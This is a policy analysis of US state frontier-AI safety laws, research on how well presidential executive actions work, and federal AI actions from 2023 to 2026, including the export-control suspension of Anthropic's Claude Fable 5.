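New York's legislators won some provisions back. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but they restored the 72-hour deadline. Developers must also report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred. New York requires developers to describe in detail how they "handle" risks, while California asks them to describe how they "approach" risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will collect fees from large developers and can write further rules.

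A few parts of the final act are stricter than the legislature's first version. The first version defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final act lowers the first threshold to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

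### Illinois and California in 2026

Illinois's SB 315 came from legislators and advocates. Mary Edly-Allen sponsored it in the Senate and Daniel Didech in the House, and the advocacy group Secure AI helped shape it. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that only five senators voted against it and that the House passed it unanimously. Illinois governors can return a bill with specific changes, but Governor JB Pritzker signed this one on 6 July 2026, and Dougherty mentions no changes he requested.

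The Illinois law follows the California and New York model, with the same revenue threshold and New York's reporting deadlines and fines. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent firm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other two states requires one. Developers can follow an equivalent federal standard instead, but only if it requires audits at least as rigorous.

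TechNet, a trade group, argued that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because there were no established national standards. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, objected instead that a developer could pass the audit by following a weak framework, as it could with the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit.

California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September, covers who is qualified to do such work. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote it and Fathom, an AI policy organization, sponsored it. An early version would have given developers of certified systems a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care, according to a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex. That might have made those developers harder to sue after an accident.

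As of July 2026, SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, with five members appointed by the governor. Technology trade groups opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law drops the commission and requires an existing state agency to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards can count as evidence but does not settle the case.

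The Senate approved an earlier version of SB 813 by 31–7 and the final version by 37–0 (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). It isn't clear who asked for the late changes, so there is no good basis for crediting or blaming Newsom for them. McNerney says the law carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert group. But a Senate committee had approved a version of the bill in April 2025, before the group finished its report, so Newsom's experts supported an idea that legislators were already considering.

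### Did the governors weaken the laws or make them possible?

The texts are strong evidence that Newsom and Hochul weakened the rules. Both legislatures had already passed the stricter bills, which needed only the governor's signature. Anyone who says that bargaining made these laws possible is therefore partly crediting the governors with removing an obstacle they had created.

Hochul's case is clearer because she eventually signed a stricter text than her supposed best offer. At least some of the weakening she first asked for was therefore not needed to get her signature. In Cameron's terms, she was more flexible than she seemed. Legislators learned this by refusing her first proposal, which risked a veto, and they might have won more by holding out longer.

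SB 1047 had powerful opponents besides Newsom, including several prominent California Democrats in Congress, as The Hill's *Newsom signs new AI rules* reports. Legislators may also have wanted the bill less than its passage suggests. Some may have voted yes because they expected a veto, as some House members may have done with the consumer agency in the 1970s. A governor who wanted strict rules could have signed SB 1047, but the law would probably have faced a harder fight afterward than SB 53 did.

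Later events partly support the second reading. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois bill, which brought back the yearly audits that Newsom had vetoed in 2024. A modest first law may have made companies more comfortable with a stronger one, since they already had to meet most of the stronger law's requirements.

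But SB 53 also gave Hochul a ready-made, weaker text to replace New York's bill with. Companies also had other reasons to change their positions by 2026. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing because he thought dangers that had once seemed abstract had arrived. It is therefore hard to know how much the earlier compromises contributed to the Illinois law.

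### Which duties apply now?

In early December 2026, California's SB 53 is the only one of these laws whose main safety duties are in force.

| Law | In force now | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts by 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports, whistleblower protection | | |
| New York RAISE Act | | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports, disclosure of ownership | |
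| Illinois SB 315 | | Disclosure of ownership, whistleblower protection | Safety frameworks, yearly audits |
| California SB 813 | | The law takes effect, with no duty on developers | State criteria for approving verification organizations |

Congress could still preempt these laws, and the Justice Department has a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It is also unclear how strictly the states will enforce these laws.

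For now, the dates affect whom developers must tell about an incident, and when. If a large developer discovers a reportable incident on 10 December 2026 that poses no immediate danger to life, it must tell California by 25 December but doesn't have to tell New York. If it discovers such an incident on 10 January 2027, it must tell New York by 13 January and California by 25 January.

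## Which executive actions change what agencies and companies do?

Executive actions have the most effect when they use power Congress has already granted and their targets have to respond. A president can often halt a government activity within days, but getting companies to do something new usually requires an agency rule, which takes years to write and may not outlast the administration.

### The advantage of acting first

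In *The presidential power of unilateral action* (1999), the political scientists Terry Moe and William Howell argued that the president's formal ability to act alone is a more important source of power than the personal bargaining skill Richard Neustadt had emphasized. The Constitution doesn't define exactly where executive power ends, and statutes leave many choices to the executive branch. A president can therefore act first, and opponents must then win a lawsuit or pass a law to undo the action.

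In the earlier example of AI rules on a line from 0 to 100, current law was at 30, the president was at 80, and the strictest bill that could survive a filibuster was at 50. Suppose an existing statute lets the president set the rules himself. To loosen them, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. If the senator who would complete that two-thirds is at 65, and the House is similar, the president can safely set the rules at 65, which is 15 points stricter than he could get through a bill, because that senator would vote against anything looser. If he set them at 80, the senator would prefer a bill at 60, and Congress could override his veto.

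Presidents have used this advantage to create agencies as well as to change policy. In the half-century after the Second World War, they created more than half of all new federal administrative agencies without an act of Congress.

But later researchers found reasons to doubt both of the example's assumptions, that agencies do what the president decides and that he wants the result he announces.

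### What happens before and after the signature

For *By Executive Order* (2021), Andrew Rudalevige studied more than 500 executive orders issued since the 1930s and more than 200 drafts that presidents never signed. He found that agencies proposed most orders and that officials across the executive branch negotiated over the text. Yeatman's *Is Presidential Administration Harder for Republican Presidents?* reports that agencies outside the Executive Office of the President, which contains the president's central staff, wrote 44 to 49 percent of the orders almost entirely by themselves.

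Rosenblum, in *Pluralizing the Executive*, explains that Rudalevige compares a president choosing who drafts an order to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. White House staff can write an order that closely matches what the president wants, but they may miss practical problems that the agency would notice. An agency knows the subject better but has its own aims. Many orders are therefore a poor measure of how far presidents can impose their will. Presidents can still influence orders that agencies draft, since they pick the agency heads, who know what the president is likely to sign.

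*"Do This! Do That!" and Nothing Will Happen* (Kennedy 2014), a study of ten agencies, concludes that agencies do not always carry out presidential orders and that scholars should study these orders as a form of bargaining, much as they study legislation. The title comes from Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen.

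Kennedy counted an agency as responding if it published a final rule that cited the order as part of its authority. His data run from 1989 to 2011. Kennedy (2014), in *Executive orders are not always effective and presidential attempts to gain control*, gives these probabilities of a response:

| What the order does | Probability that the agency issues a rule |
|---|---|
| Baseline for any order | Just under 2.5% |
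| Names the agency | About 8.5% |
| Asks for a formal rule | About 35% |
| Names the agency and asks for a formal rule | Over 67% |

Many orders set up temporary advisory committees or do other things that need no rule, so the baseline does not mean that agencies ignored more than 97 percent of orders. The last figure is more useful because it suggests that agencies failed to produce a rule about a third of the time even when the president clearly asked for one. It may still overstate the effect of asking, since presidents might request rules that an agency already plans to write. The measure also covers only whether an agency published a rule, not whether any company complied with it.

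*Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (Kennedy and Rudalevige, 2025) helps explain why agencies respond to some orders and not others. The study examined 103 orders from 1988 to 2004 and found that agencies were more likely to issue a rule if the order was specific and they had the expertise and staff to carry it out. Agencies with more legal independence from the president were less responsive to orders that the White House had written without them. A president who leaves such an agency out of the drafting may avoid an early dispute but later find that the agency doesn't carry out the policy.

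### Orders made for show

In *False Front* (2024), Kenneth Lowande argues that presidents often choose actions for their political value, knowing the actions may accomplish little. He blames a political system that expects presidents to solve problems without giving them the means. Lowande checked orders for signs that they would change something, such as a legal basis in a statute or a direct instruction to the government. About one in four domestic orders had little of either and were mainly symbolic. He explains these findings in an interview with Grossmann (2024), *Will Trump have unilateral power or just pretend he does?*

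He contrasts two of Donald Trump's first-term actions. The order creating the 1776 Commission, a panel on patriotic education, was long and cited no statute. It led to a 30-page unsigned report. Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods relied on authority from a 1970s law. The short proclamations that imposed them set out the change itself, and importers had to pay the tariffs.

News coverage can hide this difference. Reporters covered less than a third of executive actions under George H. W. Bush, but more than 60 percent in Trump's first term. Journalists can report a signing ceremony the same day, but it may take years to learn whether the policy worked. Lowande also found that presidents take more symbolic actions as elections approach and more substantive ones after the election, when they are about to leave office.

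His one-in-four estimate is based on what orders contain, so it does not show how many of the other three-quarters worked. Some substantive orders do harm. After the Newtown shooting, Barack Obama told federal police to request a trace of every gun they recovered. One small federal office handles these traces by searching paper records and microfilm, because the law forbids a computer database of gun owners. Federal police followed the order, and the extra requests overloaded the office. The wait for a trace rose from five to seven days before the order to more than two weeks after it.

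Trump ordered a border wall in his first month in office in 2017, but there was no money to carry out the order, and construction did not begin for another two years. According to Lowande, the administration built only about 50 miles of new barrier.

Moe and Howell are probably right that Congress rarely undoes what presidents do. But an order left in place may still have no effect, either because an agency neglects it or because it required nothing. Fear of public opinion also limits what presidents try. Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone* reports Dino Christenson's finding that presidents take few significant unilateral actions because Congress and the courts can turn the public against them. It also reports that presidents use unilateral tools more under divided government, though Lowande thinks many of the extra actions are symbolic.

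Trump's second term is a test of both views. He issued 217 executive orders by Thanksgiving 2025, nearly as many as the 220 in his whole first term. Rudalevige (2026), in *Swept Away*, warns against treating that count as a measure of power. On his first day, Trump ordered agencies to deliver "emergency price relief", and two days later the White House praised him for delivering it, but prices did not fall. Yet by the middle of the year, his actions had put troops in American cities, imposed billions of dollars in tariffs and ended funding for thousands of scientists and service organizations. Most of these larger effects came in areas where the president had, or claimed, broad powers under old statutes.

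### Appointments and budgets

The best-known comparison of presidential tools is Wood and Waterman's *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991). They tracked the output of seven agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan administrations, and checked whether it shifted after a new agency head arrived, the budget changed, or Congress acted. All seven agencies responded to at least some of these tools. Appointments mattered more than budgets, legislation, signals from Congress or reorganizations.

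The method uses timing to separate the effects of different tools. Suppose an agency carries out about 200 inspections a month. A new head arrives in March, inspections fall to 150 by May, and Congress cuts the agency's budget in October. The budget cut cannot explain the earlier fall. If inspections then drop to 140 in November, the cut may account for some of that second drop. The evidence is weaker when a president appoints a new head and cuts the budget in the same month, as a new administration often does.

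Much of what Reagan wanted was less regulation, which an agency can deliver by doing less. Increasing inspections is harder for a new head because the agency has to hire and train people. Political control of agencies also has limits. The EPA had ample staff committed to enforcing the clean air laws, and between 1977 and 1985 its enforcement could move in the opposite direction from what its political superiors wanted.

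Kennedy found that agencies responded more when their head shared the president's views, but that agencies with a larger share of political appointees were less likely to carry out orders. A president may therefore be more likely to get orders carried out by choosing a like-minded agency head, but less likely if loyalists also fill the ranks below. Kennedy suggests that too many appointees make an agency less competent, though he did not test that explanation.

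Budgets can have faster effects when a president stops payments. The second Trump administration froze or cancelled money that Congress had already approved, and by June 2025 GAO, Congress's auditor, had almost 40 investigations open into whether it was doing so illegally. A laboratory that loses its grant has to respond at once, even if a court later orders the government to pay. Wood and Waterman studied ordinary budget changes, so their ranking may understate the power of a president who is willing to withhold funds.

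### How long orders and rules last

About three-quarters of all executive orders have never been revoked. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) examined how long orders lasted between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis to estimate the chance that a later president revokes an order in a given year if it has lasted until then. In her account, an order's survival depends partly on features fixed at signing and partly on the politics later presidents face.

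The survival rate of executive orders can be misleading because an order can stay on the books after it stops having any effect. In 1986 Reagan issued a single order revoking more than 360 others, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. These made up about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data, and leaving out Reagan's order weakens her main results. The average survival rate also combines routine orders with disputed ones. If a president signs 40 orders and the next president revokes the eight that the parties fought over, 80 percent survive, but most of the contested policy is gone.

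Recent presidents have revoked their predecessors' orders faster. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, and Obama rescinded nine of Bush's. On 20 January 2025, Trump rescinded 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda.

Rules are slower to make and harder to reverse. In 2009, GAO reviewed 16 major rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. A president who asks for a new rule in the third year of a term may leave office before it is finished.

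Incoming administrations also try to delay rules that are already final. On the day Bush took office in 2001, his chief of staff told agencies to postpone many of Clinton's rules. Most of the final rules eventually took effect, even according to a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee account that criticized the effort. Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel only one rule before 2017, then 16 in 2017 and 2018.

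### When companies respond

Most of this research measures what agencies do, and there is much less evidence about companies. Two cases suggest that companies respond when an executive action changes their legal risk or could cost them sales to the government.

In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it. Apple and Google had removed TikTok from their app stores. The Justice Department's assurance that they would not face penalties was enough for them to restore it in February, even though the law had not changed.

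Government contracts have produced slower, longer-lasting changes. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson ordered federal contractors to take "affirmative action" against discrimination in hiring. Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) compared workplaces that became contractors at different times. Five years after a workplace became a contractor, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the workplace stopped being a contractor, perhaps because employers had improved how they screened applicants.

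Johnson's order lasted almost 60 years, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump then required contractors to certify that they ran no illegal diversity programs. A federal court objected that officials had not defined what they were trying to eliminate. A company that cannot tell what a rule requires may drop lawful programs to be safe, or change nothing and hope nobody checks.

### After the Dream Act

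The Dream Act would have offered permanent legal status to many people who came to the United States as children without legal permission. Obama supported it, and the House passed it in December 2010 by 216 to 198. In the Senate, the vote to end debate was 55 to 41, five short of the 60 needed.

In June 2012 Janet Napolitano, Obama's homeland security secretary, created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) in a three-page memo. It was clearly the president's policy, but he signed no order, so a count of executive orders would miss it. Applicants had to have arrived before they turned 16, lived in the country since June 2007, and met conditions on age, education or military service, and criminal record. For two years, the government would not try to deport approved applicants, and they could apply to renew. They could also get permission to work.

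About 800,000 people had received DACA by September 2017. It gave them neither permanent status nor a path to citizenship, which were central to the failed bill. The protection from deportation may also have made little difference to most of them, because the government was unlikely to deport them anyway. The work permits had a clearer effect. Nolan Pope (2016) compared immigrants who narrowly qualified for DACA with those who narrowly did not, and estimated that the program moved 50,000 to 75,000 people into employment. He found little effect on school attendance.

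DACA started quickly because the government was already deciding whom to deport and issuing work permits. Application fees covered the cost, so the program needed no new money from Congress. People also had a strong reason to apply, and officials could count every approval.

Trump tried to end DACA in 2017. The University of California and Microsoft were among those who sued, and in 2020 the Supreme Court blocked the attempt by 5 to 4. It agreed that the administration could end the program, but found that officials had not properly considered the effect on people who relied on it. *Persistent Unilateral Action* argues more generally that such policies can last because a president's action can strengthen a politically weak group, which can then better defend the policy after the president leaves office. DACA fits that argument well, since its recipients had jobs and employers by 2017.

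DACA survived only in part. In 2021 a federal judge in Texas ruled the program unlawful and stopped officials from approving new applicants, though they could still renew protection for people who already had it. Just over half a million people still had DACA in 2025.

In November 2014 Obama announced a larger program that would have given similar protection to up to four million parents of citizens and permanent residents. A court blocked it before anyone could apply, and a 4–4 split in the Supreme Court in 2016 left the block in place, so the program had no recipients to defend it when Trump took office.

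### After cap and trade

Obama also turned to executive action after the Senate gave up on limiting greenhouse gases in 2010. In June 2013 he told the EPA to write a rule for existing power plants under the Clean Air Act. The agency finished the Clean Power Plan in August 2015. Its goal was to cut carbon dioxide emissions from the power sector to 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. Each state would have its own target and could meet it partly by replacing coal with natural gas, wind or solar power.

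Power companies would not have had to begin complying with the Clean Power Plan until 2022. More than two dozen states sued, and in February 2016 the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to suspend the plan while the case continued. Trump ordered the EPA to reconsider it in March 2017. The agency repealed it in June 2019, about 27 months after his order, which was slightly longer than it had taken to write the rule. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA had exceeded its authority.

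Emissions reached the plan's target anyway, eleven years ahead of schedule. In 2019 power plants released about 33 percent less carbon dioxide than in 2005. Coal's share of the country's electricity had fallen from about half to less than a quarter, mainly because shale drilling had made natural gas cheap. Wind and solar power also became cheaper, with help from tax credits and state laws, and demand for electricity barely grew.

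Anyone who simply compared the years before and after 2015 would therefore wrongly credit the Clean Power Plan with the fall in emissions. Some utilities may have closed coal plants earlier because they expected the rule to take effect. But when the EPA repealed the plan, it found that enforcing the rule would most likely have made no difference to emissions. The agency had a reason to play down the plan's benefits by then, though the actual fall in emissions supports its conclusion.

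The rule could still have mattered, because a legal limit is most valuable when companies would otherwise exceed it. If gas prices had doubled, utilities might have gone back to coal, and a working rule would have limited that shift.

### A checklist for executive actions

These studies and cases suggest five conditions that someone can check before an executive action has produced any results.

1. **Existing statutory power.** A statute should already let the president or an agency do what the action requires. If the claim is new or very broad, a court may stop the action before anyone has to comply.
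2. **A capable agency.** The agency needs enough staff, money and knowledge, and a head who wants the policy to work. The gun-tracing office had too few resources for the extra requests it received.
3. **A target that must respond.** Someone should lose money, a contract, legal protection or a benefit by ignoring the action. Importers could not ignore a tariff, but companies could ignore the framework that came from Obama's cybersecurity order.
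4. **A measurable duty.** Outsiders should be able to tell whether the agency or company did what the action required. They also need an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, as the fall in power plant emissions makes clear.
5. **Survival beyond the president's term.** A finished rule is harder to withdraw than an order. Contracts, completed investments and people who rely on the policy can also make it more durable.

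The table applies the checklist to five of the actions.

| Action | Existing power | Capable agency | Target had to respond | Measurable duty | Outlasted the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor hiring order, 1965 | Yes | Yes | Yes, to keep contracts | Yes | Yes, until 2025 |
| DACA, 2012 | Disputed | Yes | Yes, once officials approved an applicant | Yes | Partly |
| Gun-trace instruction, 2013 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
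| Clean Power Plan, 2015 | No, the Supreme Court ruled | Yes | No, suspended before compliance began | Yes | No |
| 1776 Commission, 2020 | Cited no statute | Little to carry out | No | No | No, Biden abolished it |

An action can fail by missing just one of the five conditions. If it has an 80 percent chance of meeting each condition, and the chances are independent, its chance of meeting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The true figure could be higher because the conditions are related. For example, clear statutory power makes it easier to penalize those who refuse to comply.

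Whether an executive action survives the next president matters less if it is meant to have a one-time effect. A tariff can change what companies import this year even if the next president removes it. Survival matters much more for a duty to test or report on products that companies will keep developing, because they can stop testing or reporting as soon as the requirement ends. The employers Miller studied kept changing after the contractor rules no longer applied to them, but they had probably found a better way to hire. A company that gains nothing from safety reports has less reason to keep writing them.

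## What have executive actions on AI changed since 2023?

Of the federal executive actions in this period, export controls have most clearly changed what AI companies do. They have limited which chips Nvidia can sell in China, and in June 2026 they took two of Anthropic's models offline for almost three weeks. The effects of voluntary pledges are harder to judge.

To assess each action, we need to know whom it bound, what measurably changed, whether the change lasted, and whether it would have happened anyway. The last question is usually the hardest to answer, as it was for Obama's power plant rule.

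### The 2023 pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to Joe Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed on that September, and Apple signed on in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and tell the public what the models can and cannot do. The White House did not set up a way to monitor the promises.

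Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items and gave each company a point for every item its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed about 76 percent of the time, and the whole team discussed the items on which they disagreed.

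The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple did worst with four. Some items were much more popular than others:

| Item | Companies that showed they had met it |
|---|---|
| Publish what their models can do | 16 |
| Publish which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
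| Test for every kind of risk the pledge listed | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies also did badly on protecting model weights. Eleven of them scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (One passage of the study puts the average at 22.9 percent, but the scores it reports for individual companies work out to 17.)

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might protect its model weights well but not disclose how, since a detailed description could help a thief. The scores can also overstate what companies do. Half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, so they automatically got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes child exploitation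 harder to detect.

The study measured what companies were doing, not whether the pledges caused it. A company that had tested its models since 2022 would get the same credit as one that started because of its pledge. Every company described its models' abilities, but such descriptions also help sell the models. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the pledges better.

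Nobody cancelled the pledges when Trump took office, and the companies stated that they intend to follow them until regulations cover the same issues, so the pledges formally remain in place. It is unclear whether they changed much, and finding out would require similar scores from before July 2023.

### Voluntary review and the White House accord

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to create a voluntary system for testing new models with strong hacking abilities, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer can then let federal evaluators use the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

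The order bound the agencies but not the developers. A company does not have to take part, wait the full 30 days or get approval before a release. Cooperation could still help it win customers such as banks and defense contractors.

Some of this testing would have happened without the order. In the weeks before it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tested the model's safeguards with the U.S. government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had been released by 12 June, long before the agencies' 60 days ended. A better test of the order would be whether it leads other developers to give officials early access for the first time.

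The September accord covers more than hacking and, unlike the 2023 pledges, sets deadlines for internal teams, outside auditors and board reviews. CNA (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to announce by 31 December how they will monitor alignment, or whether their models behave as intended. The main aim is to stop the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

The promises differ a good deal in who can check them:

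| Promise | Deadline | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward outsiders who report flaws (2023) | None | Anyone who reads the company's reporting policy |
| Protect unreleased model weights (2023) | None | Mainly the company |
| Give officials early access to a model (June 2026 order) | Before other trusted partners get it | Federal evaluators |
| Announce a process for internal controls (accord) | 31 December 2026 | Anyone |
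| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor (accord) | 31 December 2026 | The company and its auditor, and the public if the company names the auditor |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls (accord) | 31 January 2027 | The company and its auditor |
| "Aim" to have a board committee review compliance (accord) | 31 January 2027 | The board |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. One company's auditor might try to get a model to break out of its test environment, while another's might only check that staff investigate alarms. Both companies could say they had passed an outside audit.

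It is too early to know what the accord has changed, since none of the deadlines had passed by early December. Some companies would have hired auditors anyway, because Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers by 2028. The accord may have brought those hires forward by about a year. It also states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, as Mascellino reported, but it commits nobody to doing so.

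On the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. This closely resembles what Lowande calls a symbolic action, because it changes the government's vocabulary and requires nothing of developers. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, could matter more. Crowell & Moring expects it to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

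### Biden's order and what survived it

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Part of it could bind companies because that part relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from businesses to find out whether American industry can support national defense. That power does not establish whether the Act could also support binding safety rules.

The order required the Commerce Department to make developers of very powerful models report how they were training them, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. The tests covered whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

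Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, less than three months after Biden signed the order. That September, it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that companies report quarterly, covering the past quarter and their plans for the next six months. A proposed rule is not binding, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about three months after the public comment period closed.

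The survey probably gave the government information it would not otherwise have had. Wang and colleagues found evidence that only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had voluntarily shared non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body that Biden's administration had created inside NIST. The survey did not depend on companies signing such agreements. However, Commerce promised to keep the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they were or whether officials acted on them.

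Most of the order assigned tasks to federal agencies. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, a project of Stanford's institute for AI research (HAI), counted 150 requirements. The White House said agencies had completed 21 requirements due within 90 days, and the researchers could confirm 11 of them. For requirements due within 180 days, they could confirm 49 of 69.

Those figures are probably too low, because agencies may have finished some work without publishing it. But many requirements asked for a report, a plan or an appointment, and an agency could appoint a chief AI officer on time without using AI any more safely.

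The AI Safety Institute outlasted Biden's order, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He criticized earlier regulation when he announced the change, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the center would do more or less the same work. It would still evaluate models, make voluntary agreements with companies and act as industry's main contact in the government.

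By October 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

Trump's officials found the institute useful because they also wanted models tested for security risks. But its survival alone is weak evidence that it has had an effect. NIST's consortium on AI safety grew to about 280 members, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that the agency had not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments. In 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and gave it six new task groups.

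### Trump's order against state laws

Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to look for broadband money it could withhold from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. The order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect on AI developers depends on whether courts strike laws down or states give way.

Trump's order did not stop the states most interested in frontier safety from regulating AI. New York and Illinois enacted their laws after he signed it, and California's SB 53 stayed in force.

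The order may have had more effect in other states. A legislator who expects a federal lawsuit might drop a bill or never introduce it, leaving little evidence of the order's influence. Republican state lawmakers complained in March 2026 that Trump was interfering with their AI bills, which suggests that at least some of them felt pressure. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare similar bills across states that depended to different degrees on federal broadband money.

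If the Justice Department persuaded a court to strike down SB 53, the ruling would free developers from a legal duty and might lead other states to repeal or weaken similar laws. For now, the task force's main effect is to make the future of these laws less certain.

### Why did Claude Fable 5 go offline?

A government order caused the shutdown, though Anthropic chose how to comply. The order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The ban included foreign nationals in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic.

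Anthropic responded by turning off both models for everybody. It could not easily have sorted its users by nationality that evening, because many people reach its models through software that other companies run. An American business's office tool, for example, might send Fable 5 requests from employees of several nationalities.

The company described the order, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a U.S. official confirmed it. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the order could apply to people in American offices.

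The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details, but that officials seemed worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's safeguards. The company had seen someone demonstrate the technique by finding a few minor software flaws. It said the flaws were already known and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

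The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* reports that officials said they had "proof", that Amazon had found the problem, and that the National Security Agency had looked at the findings. The officials first urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing it. The article is an unsigned rewrite of other outlets' reporting, so it deserves less weight than the company's statement or the official's confirmation. If it is accurate, Anthropic would probably have left Fable 5 online without the order.

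Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes his letter, in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce could restore the restrictions if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Breaking these promises is therefore riskier than breaking the accord, although Commerce would still have to decide to act.

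Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with new classifiers, programs that detect and block risky requests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that some routine coding and debugging requests would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, until the company could make the classifiers more accurate. Anthropic also promised the government access to future models before release. It was not clear which of these changes had persuaded officials to lift the export controls.

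The order may have influenced other companies too. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." OpenAI may have agreed because a competitor had just lost its best model, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

The administration announced a review system that gave it no power to block a model's release. Ten days later, it used export control laws to stop Fable 5, at least for a while. Companies that volunteer for reviews now know that officials may have other powers to act if the tests go badly. That might encourage some companies to cooperate, while others might share less information for fear of how officials will use it.

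### The Pentagon and the Federal Trade Commission

Anthropic and the Pentagon had already been in a dispute over the company's refusal to supply a version of its model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred the department and its partners from using the company's products.

The label went further than an ordinary decision to stop buying. If the Pentagon had let its own contract expire, defense companies could have kept using Claude in their work. The label pressured them to stop as well, which threatened business the government did not pay for directly. Anthropic continued to work with other parts of the government, which helped test Fable 5 a few months later.

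The dispute over the label went to court. The label's effect depends on which contracts customers cancelled, whether those customers later returned, and whether other developers agreed to military terms they would otherwise have refused. Even a final ruling on whether the label was lawful would not settle these questions. The two sides' public statements are poor evidence because both had reason to exaggerate.

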